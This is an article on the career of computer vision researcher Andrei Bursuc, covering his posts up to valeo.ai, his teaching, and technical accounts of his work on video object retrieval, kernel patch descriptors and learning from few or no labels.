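# Andrei Bursuc: a research career from image retrieval to valeo.ai

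## Career, posts and teaching

Andrei Bursuc is a computer vision researcher in Paris and the deputy director of valeo.ai, the artificial intelligence laboratory of the French car-parts maker Valeo. Computer vision is the branch of computer science concerned with getting information from images and video, such as whether two photographs show the same building, or which part of a street scene is road and which is pavement. Bursuc's first papers on computer vision date from 2010 and are about searching collections of video. Most of the later ones, written at Valeo, are about neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on example data. Bursuc has worked with Spyros Gidaris, Matthieu Cord and others on ways to train these networks with few human labels, and with Gianni Franchi on ways to tell when a network's answer is likely to be wrong.

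Valeo.ai does research for assisted and autonomous driving. Its staff publish at academic conferences and release much of their code. Valeo sorts their work into three themes: understanding a scene through several sensors, learning from little data and annotation, and building dependable models. AI-Pulse's *Andrei Bursuc* (2025), a biography for a conference talk, lists almost the same three themes as Bursuc's own research subjects.

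### From Bucharest to Safran Tech

Bursuc's personal web page gives years for some posts but not others. Bursuc received a degree from the Politehnica University of Bucharest in 2009, which Bursuc calls a BSc and AI-Pulse calls an engineering degree. A PhD followed in 2012 at Mines ParisTech and Télécom SudParis, two engineering schools in the Paris region, under Françoise Prêteux and Titus Zaharia. Bursuc worked closely with the French branch of Bell Labs, then part of the telecoms company Alcatel-Lucent. Their 2012 paper *Dynamic Detection of Visual Entities* lists Bursuc under both Bell Labs and the ARTEMIS department of Télécom SudParis, Zaharia under ARTEMIS, and Prêteux under Mines. The start date of the doctorate is not published, but the earliest papers with both supervisors are from 2010, so it can hardly have begun later than that.

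The subject was content-based video retrieval, which means searching video by what the pictures contain rather than by titles or tags. Two ideas from this period recur throughout Bursuc's work. The first is the local descriptor, a vector (a list of numbers) that summarises a small patch of an image. A common method records how strongly and in which direction the brightness changes at each pixel in the patch, then adds up the records. Two photographs of the same window corner, taken from slightly different places, should then give similar vectors, so a program can match the patches by comparing their vectors.

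A large collection holds too many descriptors to compare pair by pair. The usual remedy is to group a sample of them into clusters and keep the centre of each cluster as a "visual word". Each new descriptor then counts as an occurrence of the nearest word, and an image becomes a bag of visual words, a tally of how often each word occurs in it. This loses information, because two nearly identical descriptors can fall on either side of a cluster border and become different words, and the tally does not record where in the image each word occurs. Bursuc and Zaharia (2013), in *ARTEMIS at TRECVID 2013*, used a vocabulary of one million words to look for objects in a television series.

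Bursuc's short biographies leave a gap between the PhD in 2012 and a postdoctoral post in 2014. That 2013 paper lists Bursuc as still at Télécom SudParis, though Bursuc's role there is unclear.

In 2014 Bursuc became a postdoc with Hervé Jégou in Rennes at Inria, the French national institute for research in digital science. Bursuc worked on descriptors for image retrieval and for fine-grained classification (telling apart classes that look alike), which led to papers on matching image patches in 2015. Bursuc then did a second postdoc at Inria Paris, analysing crowds in video with Josef Sivic and Ivan Laptev in the Willow team. After that Bursuc became a research scientist at Safran Tech, the research centre of the aerospace company Safran.

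The exact dates of Bursuc's posts at Willow and Safran are not published, but other records narrow them down. ENS's *Deep Learning* (2017), the page for a course at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris from October to December 2017, lists him as an instructor from Safran, with a Safran e-mail address. His time at Willow and his move to Safran therefore fall between 2014 and the autumn of 2017. His affiliation is already valeo.ai on the November 2018 preprint by Mukundan, Tolias and colleagues (2018), *Understanding and Improving Kernel Local Descriptors*, so he changed employer between the autumn of 2017 and November 2018. For the next edition of the course, which began in September 2018, ENS's *Deep Learning* (2018) gives a private e-mail address for Bursuc and no employer, while the five other assistants have Facebook addresses. The private address is only weak evidence that he was between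 jobs.

Bursuc's selected publications do not fill the gap, since none is dated 2016, 2017 or 2018 and none is about crowds. Some of the work from Safran probably appeared only after he moved. *Dense Classification and Implanting for Few-Shot Learning* (Lifchitz, Avrithis and colleagues, March 2019) presented a method for learning new classes from a handful of examples. Yann Lifchitz was at Inria and Safran, and Sylvaine Picard was at Safran. Bursuc was by then at valeo.ai, though the research may have begun before he moved there.

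### Valeo.ai under two directors

Valeo founded the laboratory in June 2017 and on 30 January 2018 announced its first scientific director, Patrick Pérez, a computer vision researcher who had worked at Inria, Microsoft Research and Technicolor. He was due to start in early March (Valeo, 2018). The team seems to date its start from his arrival, since it celebrated its fifth anniversary in March 2023. Bursuc joined within a year and a half of the June 2017 founding.

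Most of Bursuc's work at the laboratory follows from two of its concerns. One is the cost of labelling images. A car with cameras collects images cheaply, but somebody then has to mark every pedestrian and kerb in them, which Valeo calls complex, costly and time-consuming. Self-supervised learning is one way to reduce this work. Researchers first train a network on a task whose answers are already in the data, such as predicting a hidden part of an image. They hope that what the network learns will also be useful for practical tasks, so that a small set of labelled images is enough to finish the training.

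The other concern is failure on the road. A network trained to sort things into a fixed list of classes assigns one of them to every input, so it labels a mattress on a motorway as a car, a piece of road or something else on the list. An uncertainty estimate is a number given with the answer that should be high when the answer is likely to be wrong. If the weather worsens or something blocks a sensor, Valeo wants the system to keep working or at least diagnose the problem, so that another system or a human can take over.

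Bursuc was a research scientist and Cord was principal scientist on an early Valeo team list, from about 2020 or 2021. On a later list, whose latest news is from September 2023, Bursuc was a senior scientist and Pérez was still scientific director and Valeo's vice-president for AI. Pérez left that autumn to become chief executive of Kyutai, a new non-profit laboratory in Paris for open AI research. Kyutai (2023) announced its launch on 17 November, with nearly 300 million euros from the telecoms group iliad, the shipping group CMA CGM and the American organisation Schmidt Futures. Artefact's *Patrick Pérez*, another speaker biography, confirms that he was at Valeo from 2018 to 2023. The exact date he left is not public, but the September list and the launch narrow it to a period of about two months.

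Cord took over as scientific director. Bursuc became deputy scientific director between September 2023 and July 2024, very likely as a result of Pérez's departure. The two lead the team in 2026, and Cord is also a professor at Sorbonne University. Valeo's corporate site lists Cord as scientific director but still lists Bursuc as senior research scientist. He may hold that title as well as deputy scientific director, since AI-Pulse gives him both.

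Bursuc had other links to Kyutai besides Pérez. Jégou, Bursuc's supervisor in Rennes, was among the six scientists at its launch, as were Alexandre Défossez and Neil Zeghidour, who had helped with the 2018 course at the École Normale Supérieure.

Bursuc is also an associate researcher at Inria, in Astra, a joint team of Inria and Valeo. According to Valeo (2025), the partners created it in February 2022 for four years, under Fawzi Nashashibi of Inria and Benazouz Bradai of Valeo. In January 2025 it had around thirty members, six of them from valeo.ai, and worked on perception, locating the vehicle, deciding its manoeuvres, and pooling data from several vehicles. Bursuc works on perception, which the team began researching in October 2022. The four years ended in February 2026, so the post that AI-Pulse mentioned in 2025 may have changed since.

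The laboratory made its most recent large commitment on 13 October 2026, when Valeo and KE:SAI (2026) announced that they would build driving models together and release the code, trained models and datasets. KE:SAI is a non-profit laboratory in Tübingen and Paris. Its two founders are Kyutai, which Pérez left Valeo to join, and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, part of a European network of machine learning researchers to which Bursuc also belongs. KE:SAI launched on 20 May, according to Cyber Valley's *Kyutai and ELLIS Tübingen launch KE:SAI* (2026).

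The partners want one compact model that can drive different vehicles with different sensors. They plan to train it first on recordings of real driving. Because recordings contain few dangerous moments, the second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. This takes place in simulations, where the researchers can make rare situations occur as often as they like. The announcement does not mention Bursuc, so it is unclear from it what part, if any, Bursuc has in the project. The partners do cite VaVAM, an open driving model from valeo.ai that Bursuc co-authored with at least fifteen others, as earlier work.

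### Teaching

Bursuc was interested in engineering education before taking research posts in industry. As a student, Bursuc represented students' views in European projects on the subject, and from 2010 to 2013 sat on the administrative council of SEFI, the European Society for Engineering Education.

Bursuc's main teaching commitment is Deep Learning: Do-It-Yourself, a course on training neural networks with many layers, taught at École Polytechnique with the mathematician and computer scientist Marc Lelarge since 2019. The two had already taught it in 2017 at the École Normale Supérieure with the physicist Florent Krzakala, in nine two-hour sessions. The students were doctoral candidates in physics who wanted to use neural networks in their own field, which may account for the course's practical bent. In one exercise they trained a network to predict the next character of a text, then used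 it to generate text in the style of Nietzsche. Lelarge ran the longer 2018 edition, with Bursuc as one of six helpers. Bursuc's slides are from the 30 November session, which covered what goes on "under the hood" and how to organise code. The course pages for the Polytechnique years do not show which of the two taught each lesson.

The course aims to help students understand papers and code they find online and adapt them to their own projects as soon as possible, according to *Deep Learning Do It Yourself!* on dataflowr, the site where the teachers keep the material. The course therefore avoids high-level tools that build a network in a few lines. Students write in PyTorch, a programming library that leaves the network's working parts visible.

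In the first session of the course, students take VGG, a large network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, and adapt it to tell dogs from cats. They do this before anyone has explained why it works, with the reassurance in the notes that "you do not need to understand everything to run a deep learning model". The following sessions go back over each step. Students learn how the library computes gradients, which show the direction in which to change each parameter to reduce the error, and they build a small network that reads handwritten digits. The first Polytechnique edition, which dataflowr's *DLDIY (2019)* (2019) sets out lesson by lesson, ran from January to April 2019. It went on to cover recommender systems, networks for sequences such as text, and pairs of networks in which one generates images and the other learns to tell them from real ones. The course still opened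 with the dogs and cats exercise in 2023, according to the schedule dataflowr published for that year.

Some exercises are close to Bursuc's research. In one, students train a "siamese" network, which turns two images of digits into two vectors and learns to place the vectors near each other when the digit is the same. Hand-designed local descriptors also allow images to be compared as vectors, but here the network learns the vectors through training. For homework in 2019, students built an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The correct output is the input itself, so no labels are needed. The lesson on word vectors also uses unlabelled data. Students train a model on plain sentences to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, and keep the vectors it learns. The autoencoder and word-vector exercises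 are small examples of self-supervised learning.

Bursuc has also taught other researchers through tutorials at the large computer vision conferences. In 2020 Bursuc, Gidaris and Karteek Alahari of Inria were to give one at CVPR on few-shot, self-supervised and incremental learning, which involves adding new classes to a network without making it worse at recognising the old ones. At ECCV in 2022 Bursuc and Gidaris ran "Self-supervision on wheels", about self-supervised learning from driving data. The laboratory's news also lists a tutorial on the reliability of deep learning at ICCV in 2023, without naming the speakers. Bursuc may well have been one of them, as AI-Pulse also credits Bursuc with tutorials on reliability and uncertainty estimation.

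### Author order

Bursuc's place in the author lists changes sharply with the move into industry. Bursuc is first author of ten of the twelve papers listed from 2010 to 2013. Of the two from 2015, Bursuc is first author of one and second author of the other. Bursuc is not first author of any of the nearly fifty entries from 2019 to 2025.

In computer vision, the first author is usually the person who did most of the experiments and writing, very often a doctoral student, and senior advisers tend to be listed towards the end. The early papers fit this pattern, with Bursuc, then a student, listed before Zaharia and Prêteux. On many later papers, Bursuc is listed among the supervisors. For example, Mohammad Fahes is first author of three papers from 2023 and 2024, followed each time by Tuan-Hung Vu, Bursuc, Pérez and Raoul de Charette. De Charette's list of students shows that these four jointly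 supervised Fahes as a doctoral student.

Other cases are harder to interpret. Gidaris is first author and Bursuc second on four papers about learning with few or no labels, but Gidaris was a fellow research scientist at valeo.ai, not Bursuc's student. The author order therefore does not show whether Bursuc contributed nearly as much as Gidaris or much less. It also does not show who had the idea, which may have come from the fifth author or from a conversation with someone who is not listed. The drop in first authorships is thus poor evidence that Bursuc did less research after 2019. It fits equally well with his having begun to work through students and colleagues. For any single paper, only a statement from its authors about who did what could settle how much he contributed.

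## Finding objects in video and matching image patches

In the task Bursuc's doctoral papers address, a user pauses a video, roughly marks something in the frame, such as a man in a striped shirt, and asks for every other appearance of it. By 2012 programs were fairly good at finding categories that researchers had chosen in advance, because they could train on many labelled examples. Nobody can collect such examples for every object a user might mark, so the program has to work from one picture and an imprecise outline.

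### Grouping regions by colour

Most systems of the time searched by visual words, which depend on finding distinctive points in the image, and a plain shirt has few of them. In 2012 Bursuc and colleagues tried regions of colour instead. Their program picks keyframes, still images that stand for each shot, and splits each keyframe into an average of about 200 regions of roughly even colour. It gives each region the mean colour of its pixels. An object is then a group of touching regions, described by a list of colours and the share of the object's area that each covers.

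To compare a candidate group with the query, the program adds up the similarities of all pairs of colours within the query, including each colour with itself, weighting each pair by the two colours' shares. It adds the same sum for the candidate, then subtracts twice the sum for pairs that take one colour from each. Suppose the query is a shirt that is half red and half white, and red, white and green count as completely dissimilar. If the candidate is one third red, one third white and one third green wall, the distance is 1/2 + 1/3 − 2/3, or 1/6, compared with zero if the wall is left out.

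The program has to find which regions are wall. A loose filter discards regions whose colour is far from the query's, and each connected group among the rest becomes a candidate. The program then adds or removes regions to reduce the distance, and Bursuc and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. Basic greedy search repeatedly drops the worst region for as long as the distance falls. It can stop too early, when one removal would make the match slightly worse but the next would make it much better. Relaxed greedy search can continue past such a removal because it tolerates a small rise in the distance, set at 10% in the main test. Simulated annealing switches regions in and out, and sometimes accepts a switch that raises the distance. It accepts a rise of E with probability exp(−E/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls step by step, so harmful switches become rare towards the end.

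The test collection was 34 videos, about 15 hours in all. The 12 queries were all people, whom the program could recognise only by their general appearance, mostly their clothes. If P frames in the collection are relevant, the main score is the share of them that appear in the top P results. Within the video that the query came from, annealing scored 70% and took about 800 seconds a query, while relaxed greedy search scored 67% in about 11 seconds. A three-point gain hardly justifies waiting some seventy times as long, and with only 12 queries it could be chance. Over the whole collection, the wait grew to more than five hours for annealing and four and a half minutes for relaxed greedy search.

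Basic greedy search reached 51% using RGB, the red, green and blue values in which computers usually store colour. The 70% and 67% are for CIE-Lab, a colour space in which distances are closer to the differences people see. Moving to CIE-Lab gained the greedy methods 12 or 13 points, so basic greedy search probably reached about 63% there. Tolerating small rises therefore added about four points, rather than the sixteen between 51% and 67%.

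The distance does not depend on where the colours lie. A red shirt over white trousers has the same description as a white shirt over red trousers, if the areas match. Bursuc and colleagues said the next step was to add spatial information. Meanwhile, they built the search into OVIDIUS, their web platform for browsing video. A viewer could move through a film by scene or shot, mark an object, and get a row of matches, most similar first.

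### From words to a visual query

TRECVID, an annual evaluation of video search run by the American standards institute NIST, includes an "instance search" task that is close to the problem Bursuc studied for his doctorate. Competitors receive a few example images of a person, object or place and must find the clips that contain it. In *Multi-modal query expansion for video object instances retrieval* (2013), Bursuc and Zaharia examined how well a program could do this with only a short text, such as "Brooklyn bridge tower", instead of example images.

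Their program sends the text to the photo site Flickr and downloads the first 25 to 100 results. To remove wrong results, it compares every pair of photographs using a local descriptor called RootSIFT, and links two photographs if at least five of their points match in a geometrically consistent way. A picture of something else usually has no links and is discarded. The linked photographs form groups, each showing the object from a similar view. Fifty results for the Eiffel Tower gave six groups. The method is meant to separate views such as the tower at night and the tower from one of its pillars.

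The program takes the best-connected photograph from each group and builds a bag of visual words around it. Bursuc and Zaharia tried two versions. The first uses only the points in that photograph but gives more weight to those that matched in other photographs, so a point with three matches counts four times. The second pools the descriptors from all the photographs that matched the best-connected one. The second version worked better, presumably because it covers more variation in the object's appearance.

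They tested the method on 21 topics and about 75,000 Flickr clips. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant results appear earlier, averaged over the topics. With 100 photographs, pooled descriptors and a single merged query, the method scored 0.0967. The median entry in TRECVID 2012 scored 0.0795, although those entrants had example images with pixel-level outlines of the object. The method scored 0.0787 with 50 photographs, slightly below the median, and only 0.0558 with 25.

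Since the median comes from other people's systems, a fairer comparison is with Bursuc and Zaharia's own system running on the official example images. That scored 0.095, so starting from words worked about as well as starting from the example images. Using both, with 50 Flickr photographs, raised the score to 0.121. All these scores are low in absolute terms, and the method needs an object that has a name and that many people have photographed, so it would not help to find the man in the striped shirt. The test may also have favoured Flickr photographs, since the clips came from Flickr too. Adding results from Google and Bing lowered the score, which Bursuc and Zaharia attributed to drawings, paintings and duplicates.

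For the 2013 competition, which used 189 hours of the BBC series *EastEnders*, Bursuc and Zaharia went back to example images and tested how much of each clip to describe. One version sampled every twelfth frame, followed points from frame to frame and recorded each point only when it was new, so that a static background would not dominate the count. The other kept only the frame with the most detected points in each clip, since blurred frames have few. The single-frame version performed better, but this is weak evidence about the value of the extra frames. To save computation, Bursuc and Zaharia had shrunk them from 768 by 576 pixels to about 384 by 288, which makes small objects hard to find. They also suspected a bug in the code for the many-frame version.

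### A descriptor without bins

All of this work after the colour method used the RootSIFT variant of SIFT, the standard local descriptor at the time. At Inria in Rennes, Bursuc worked with Giorgos Tolias and Hervé Jégou on a replacement for SIFT.

SIFT describes a patch with 128 numbers. It divides the patch into a four-by-four grid and, in each square, adds up the gradients (the changes in brightness at each pixel) separately for eight bins of direction. As with visual words, borders can separate things that are nearly the same. If one bin ends at 45 degrees, gradients at 44 and 46 degrees fall into different bins, while gradients at 46 and 89 degrees share one. SIFT reduces this problem by spreading each gradient over neighbouring bins, but it still relies on bins.

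Bursuc, Tolias and Jégou (2015), in *Kernel Local Descriptors with Implicit Rotation Matching*, did away with them. Their starting point is a match kernel, which compares two patches P and Q by comparing every pixel p of one with every pixel q of the other and adding up the results:

M(P, Q) = Σ Σ k(p, q)

Here k is a similarity that decreases smoothly as two pixels become less alike in position and gradient direction, so a small change in either causes only a small change in k. The sum is far too slow to compute directly, because two patches of 64 by 64 pixels have almost 17 million pairs of pixels.

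An explicit feature map removes the double sum. This is a function ψ that turns a pixel into a vector, chosen so that the dot product ψ(p) · ψ(q) is approximately k(p, q). A sum of dot products over all pairs equals the dot product of the two sums:

M(P, Q) ≈ (Σ ψ(p)) · (Σ ψ(q))

The program therefore adds up the vectors of all the pixels in a patch once, giving more weight to pixels that have a strong gradient or lie near the centre. It scales the total to length 1 and stores it as the patch's descriptor. Comparing two patches then takes one dot product.

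It remains to find ψ. For two angles that differ by Δ, the similarity comes from the von Mises distribution, which plays the part of the bell curve for angles. Tolias, Furon and Jégou (2014), in *Orientation covariant aggregation of local descriptors with embeddings*, had scaled it to run from 1 for equal angles to 0 for opposite ones:

k(Δ) = (exp(κ cos Δ) − exp(−κ)) / (2 sinh κ)

κ sets how quickly the similarity falls. Because the function is periodic and symmetric, it equals a series of cosines, γ₀ + γ₁ cos Δ + γ₂ cos 2Δ and so on, and the first few terms give a fair approximation. Each cosine then splits into products of a term in a and a term in b, since cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b. If the series stops at cos NΔ, the angle a becomes a vector of 2N + 1 numbers: √γ₀, followed by √γₙ cos(na) and √γₙ sin(na) for each n from 1 to N.

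The two calculations agree in a small example with only two terms, where γ₀ and γ₁ are both 0.5 and the angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The direct similarity is 0.5 + 0.5 cos 60°, which is 0.75. The vectors are (0.707, 0.707, 0) and (0.707, 0.354, 0.612), and their dot product is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0, also 0.75. A narrower, more precise similarity requires a larger κ and more terms, and therefore longer vectors.

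k is the product of one such similarity for each of a pixel's attributes. The vector for k contains every product of one entry from each attribute's vector. With three attributes and series up to order 3, 2 and 2, those vectors have 7, 5 and 5 entries, so the vector for k has 7 × 5 × 5 = 175.

Liefeng Bo, Xiaofeng Ren and Dieter Fox published kernel descriptors in 2010. Bursuc, Tolias and Jégou's 2015 version uses a different approximation, which needs fewer components for the same accuracy. It also needs no labelled training data, and a researcher sets its few parameters by trial on a validation set.

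### Rotation

Before computing SIFT, a program usually rotates each patch so that its dominant gradient direction points the same way. If it gets that direction slightly wrong, it compares two views of the same window corner at different angles. To deal with this, the 2015 descriptor records a pixel's position in polar coordinates, as a distance from the centre and an angle around it, and measures the gradient direction relative to that angle.

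A pixel directly to the right of the patch's centre has a position angle of 0 degrees. If its gradient points straight up, at 90 degrees, the relative direction is 90 degrees. If the patch turns by 30 degrees, the pixel moves to 30 degrees and its gradient to 120, so the relative direction is still 90. Its distance from the centre is also unchanged, while the position angle of every pixel increases by 30 degrees.

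The similarity of two patches, as a function of how far one of them turns, is therefore another short series of sines and cosines. A program can compute its coefficients once, then try any number of angles with little extra work and without processing the pixels again. For the corresponding method on whole images, Tolias, Furon and Jégou had calculated that the coefficients of a series up to N = 3 take 13 units of work, compared with 7 for an ordinary dot product, so searching over all rotations takes less work than two comparisons.

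Tolias and colleagues also pointed out that the shortcut does not work directly after a non-linear step has been applied to the vector, such as taking the square root of each entry. They used such a step in their own experiments because it improved the results, so they compared eight rotated copies of the query instead.

### Results on patches

Researchers usually tested patch descriptors on a dataset by Matthew Brown and colleagues, with patches from photographs of the Statue of Liberty, Notre Dame and Yosemite. True matches are pairs of patches that show the same physical point, as determined from a 3D reconstruction of each site. Researchers set the threshold so that a descriptor accepts 95% of the true matches, then measure the share of false pairs it also accepts.

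*KDE*, the code Bursuc, Tolias and Jégou released with the paper, includes results for all six combinations of training and test site. With Notre Dame for training and Liberty for testing, RootSIFT accepted 29.64% of the false pairs. Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the descriptors vary most, reduced this to 19.34%. The kernel descriptor, with similar treatment and 80 numbers per patch, accepted 11.73%. It also beat both versions of RootSIFT on the other five combinations. Because the treatment includes a non-linear step, these figures probably measure the descriptor itself, without any gain from the search over rotations.

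Removing the bins seems to have helped mainly in combination with the PCA and square roots applied afterwards. In later tests by Mukundan and colleagues, the polar descriptor without these steps accepted 22.42% of false pairs on average, not far below RootSIFT's 26.14%. With them, the averages fell to 8.30% for the polar descriptor and 17.51% for RootSIFT.

### Whole images

The same mathematics can compare sets of descriptors in images instead of sets of pixels in patches. Rotating every patch to a standard direction makes a search robust to rotation but discards too much information. Two images can then match well even if their corresponding patches differ by different rotations, which never happens when a camera tilts.

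Tolias, Furon and Jégou addressed this in 2014 by attaching each patch's original direction to its descriptor, as a seven-number vector like the one above. A pair of patches then counts fully only if both their content and their directions agree. On Holidays, a standard collection of holiday photographs, adding up an image's descriptors gave a mean average precision of 35.4%, and adding them up with directions gave 59.5%. The second vector was seven times as long, so the comparison favored it. A fairer comparison, using vectors of equal length, showed a smaller gain. On a collection of about 105,000 images, mostly distractors added to a set of Oxford buildings, directions raised the score of a common method called VLAD from 24.0% to 27.5% after compression to 128 numbers.

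Bursuc was not an author of that paper but joined for the journal version, *Rotation and translation covariant match kernels for image retrieval* (Tolias, Bursuc and colleagues, 2015). This version extended the method from the directions of patches to their positions, so it can score many shifts of one image against another as efficiently as it scores rotations.

### Whitening, and the lead of learned descriptors

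Polar coordinates are sensitive to small shifts near the centre of the patch, where moving a pixel from just right of the centre to just left changes its angle from 0 to 180 degrees. Ordinary x and y coordinates are less sensitive to small shifts but more sensitive to rotation. Mukundan, Tolias and Ondřej Chum combined the two in *Multiple-Kernel Local-Patch Descriptor* (2017). Bursuc and Jégou joined them for the longer paper published in 2019.

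Joining the polar and Cartesian vectors raised the share of false pairs from 22.42% for polar alone to 25.37%, because the weaker Cartesian part counts as much as the stronger polar one. The remedy is whitening, which rescales the directions in descriptor space so that those that vary most no longer dominate the dot product. Full whitening also magnifies directions that contain mostly noise. Mukundan and colleagues therefore tried two milder versions that need no labels, and a supervised one that uses known matching pairs to reduce the weight of directions in which true matches differ. They also proved that with supervised whitening the relative weight of the two vectors doesn't affect the result, so it needs no tuning.

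The table gives their averages over the six combinations of sites, alongside published results for four supervised methods: a 2014 descriptor by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, and the neural networks MatchNet (2015), L2-Net (2017) and HardNet (2017).

| Descriptor | Trained on labelled pairs | Numbers per patch | False pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RootSIFT | no | 128 | 26.14% |
| Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman | yes | 73–77 | 10.38% |
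| Polar kernel descriptor (2015) | no | 128 | 8.30% |
| MatchNet | yes | 4,096 | 7.75% |
| Polar and Cartesian, whitening without labels | no | 128 | 6.79% |
| Polar and Cartesian, supervised whitening | yes | 128 | 5.98% |
| L2-Net | yes | 128 | 2.22% |
| HardNet | yes | 128 | 1.51% |

In 2015 Bursuc and colleagues wrote that their descriptor was superior to methods based on supervised learning. The claim was fair for most methods of the time, although MatchNet, from the same year, did slightly better with a vector 32 times as long. It no longer held two years later, when HardNet accepted about a quarter as many false pairs as even the improved kernel descriptor, with a vector of the same length.

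The kernel descriptor still had some practical advantages. Learning the whitening took less than a minute, while the networks needed hours or days, and the researchers could map which pixels contributed to a match. These maps showed that whitening stops a program from counting the same long edge many times. The label-free versions also worked better on new data than the supervised one. When Mukundan and colleagues learned the whitening on the tourist sites and tested it on HPatches, a newer and more varied collection, the better label-free version scored 37.16% mean average precision at matching, compared with 32.58% for the supervised version. But HardNet and L2-Net stayed ahead on all three HPatches tasks, although other researchers had reported that networks generalise poorly.

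Researchers later trained networks to find and match points as well. D2-Net finds and describes points jointly, and SuperGlue learns to match points between two images. But rotation remained difficult. *DRKF* (2022), which proposed a way to make descriptors less sensitive to it, still called rotation invariance in image matching "an open question".

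## Learning with few or no labels at Safran Tech and valeo.ai

The networks that outperformed Bursuc's kernel descriptor learned from pairs of matching patches, which a computer can find automatically from a 3D reconstruction. Most industrial tasks have no such source of labels. Gidaris, Bursuc and colleagues write in *Boosting Few-Shot Visual Learning with Self-Supervision* (2019) that a network needs hundreds or thousands of labelled images of each category to recognise it reliably. The driving dataset nuScenes required more than 100,000 manual object annotations for only about five and a half hours of driving, as Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues point out in *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025).

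### A handful of examples

In few-shot learning, researchers train a network on many labelled images of "base" classes. They then give it one, five or ten labelled images of each of several new classes and measure how often it classifies other images of those classes correctly. The usual test is miniImageNet, which has 100 classes of 600 small photographs each, with 20 classes kept back as new ones. Each trial uses five new classes, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A simple method averages the network's vectors for each class's labelled images into a "prototype" and assigns each other image to the class with the nearest prototype.

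Lifchitz and colleagues changed both stages in the paper that probably began at Safran. Near its output, a convolutional network describes an image by a grid of vectors, for example five by five, each covering one region. Most methods average the grid and classify the average, so a network can do well by relying on one telling detail. Lifchitz and colleagues instead classified every cell separately, using the image's only label as the right answer for each, and added up the errors. This "dense classification" pushes the network to recognise all the parts of an object.

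The implants are added in the second stage. Retraining a whole network on five photographs per class can quickly destroy what it has learned from the base classes, so Lifchitz and colleagues froze the network and added 16 new channels, or feature detectors, to each convolutional layer in its last block. These implants take input from the old channels, and training changes only the implants. During training, each labelled image in turn serves as the test image while the others form the prototypes, so the method needs at least two images per class.

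With one image per class, dense classification raised accuracy from 58.61% to 62.53%. With five, it raised accuracy from 76.40% to 78.95%, and the implants raised it further to 79.77%, so most of the gain came from dense classification, the simpler of the two ideas. TADAM, the best earlier method in the paper's comparison, had scored 58.50% with one image and 76.70% with five, though Gidaris and colleagues list another method, LEO, at 61.76% and 77.59%. The gains were smaller on FC100, a dataset of even smaller images, where the two ideas together added one point with five images per class.

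On a network with only four layers, dense classification lowered one-image accuracy from 54.28% to 49.84%. Each cell in such a shallow network covers a smaller region of the image, so Lifchitz and colleagues thought some cells probably contained no part of the object, even though the training still gave them the object's label.

Bursuc also lists a 2019 paper with Kevin Osanlou that combined a neural network for graphs with tree search to plan routes under constraints.

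At valeo.ai, Bursuc worked on few-shot learning with Gidaris, Nikos Komodakis, Pérez and Cord. They kept the standard first stage of training but added a task that needs no labels. They rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and a small additional network predicted the rotation from the main network's features. Training minimises the sum of the errors on the two tasks. To recognise that a dog is upside down, a network must have learned something about dogs. They also tried cutting each image into a three-by-three grid and training the network to predict where an outer patch lay relative to the central one.

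With five images per class, the rotation task raised accuracy on miniImageNet from 78.43% to 79.87%. The comparison network also trained on rotated images but did not have to predict the rotation, so seeing rotated images does not explain the gain. The result is almost the same as that of Lifchitz and colleagues, but it was obtained with a different, deeper network. In one combination of method and dataset, the rotation task lowered accuracy by half a point.

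The gains were larger when labels were also scarce in the first stage. Gidaris and colleagues kept the labels for only 5% of the base images, or 30 per class. With those labels alone, one-image accuracy was 39.05%. Adding the rotation task on the labelled images raised it to 43.60%, and also applying the task to the unlabelled 95% raised it to 47.25%. Unlabelled images from different classes worked nearly as well, at 46.95%. This is useful in practice because a company with millions of unsorted images can't know in advance whether they show the right classes.

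But rotation could not replace labels, since a network trained on rotation alone scored 43.43% with one image per class, compared with 58.59% for one trained on all the base labels.

### Predicting bags of visual words

Learning without labels had worked much better for language models, which learned to predict missing words, than for image models trained to predict missing pixels or colours. A single pixel means little, and a small shift in brightness changes the correct prediction but not what the picture shows. In *Learning Representations by Predicting Bags of Visual Words*, Gidaris, Bursuc and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a network to predict visual words instead.

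They start with a network already trained on the rotation task, freeze it, and run it on every training image to get a grid of vectors per image. They then use the k-means algorithm to build a vocabulary of K centres, placed to minimise the total squared distance from the vectors to their nearest centres. The vocabulary had 2,048 words for CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, and 20,000 for ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes.

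For each image, the program makes a bag of visual words from the cells of the grid and divides the counts by their total. The resulting histogram is the target for a second network, which starts from random values. This network receives a copy of the image altered by changes such as cropping, stretching, flipping and shifts in colour, and must predict the histogram of the original.

Suppose the vocabulary has four words, which happen to correspond to road, car, sky and tree. (Real visual words have no names, and many match nothing that a person would name.) The grid has two rows of four cells:

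| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| sky | sky | car | car |
| road | road | road | road |

The counts are 4, 2, 2 and 0, so the target is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0). The program then crops the image to its right half, which contains two cells of car and two of road. A network whose prediction is based only on the crop's contents might output (0.48, 0.48, 0.02, 0.02). One that has learned that streets usually have sky above them might output (0.48, 0.25, 0.25, 0.02).

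Training reduces the cross-entropy, −Σ yₖ log pₖ, where yₖ is the target share of word k and pₖ the predicted share. With natural logarithms, the first prediction has a cross-entropy of 1.53 and the second 1.06, close to the minimum of 1.04. To reduce it, the network has to infer what lies outside the crop and ignore colour changes that do not affect the histogram.

For ImageNet, Gidaris and colleagues recorded only whether each word occurred, so the target in the example would be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). They also pasted patches from one image into another and mixed the two images' targets in proportion to area. The second network can then supply the vocabulary for a third, and so on.

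They judged the features by freezing the network and training a single added layer with labels. On CIFAR-100, the rotation network scored 60.3%, the second network 71.5%, and the network from the third round of word prediction 74.5%. Full training with labels gave 79.5%. A competing method, which assigns each whole image to one cluster and trains the network to predict that cluster, reached 65.4% from the same starting network. This is good evidence that the histogram itself helped, since the group had tuned the competing method and given it the same image alterations.

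Many self-supervised methods train a network to distinguish each image from all the others, even when the images are heavily altered. Street scenes mostly look alike and may differ only by a pedestrian or a car, so the group also expected a task about local content to suit them better. The argument is plausible, but the paper has no experiment on driving images.

### What the method shares with retrieval

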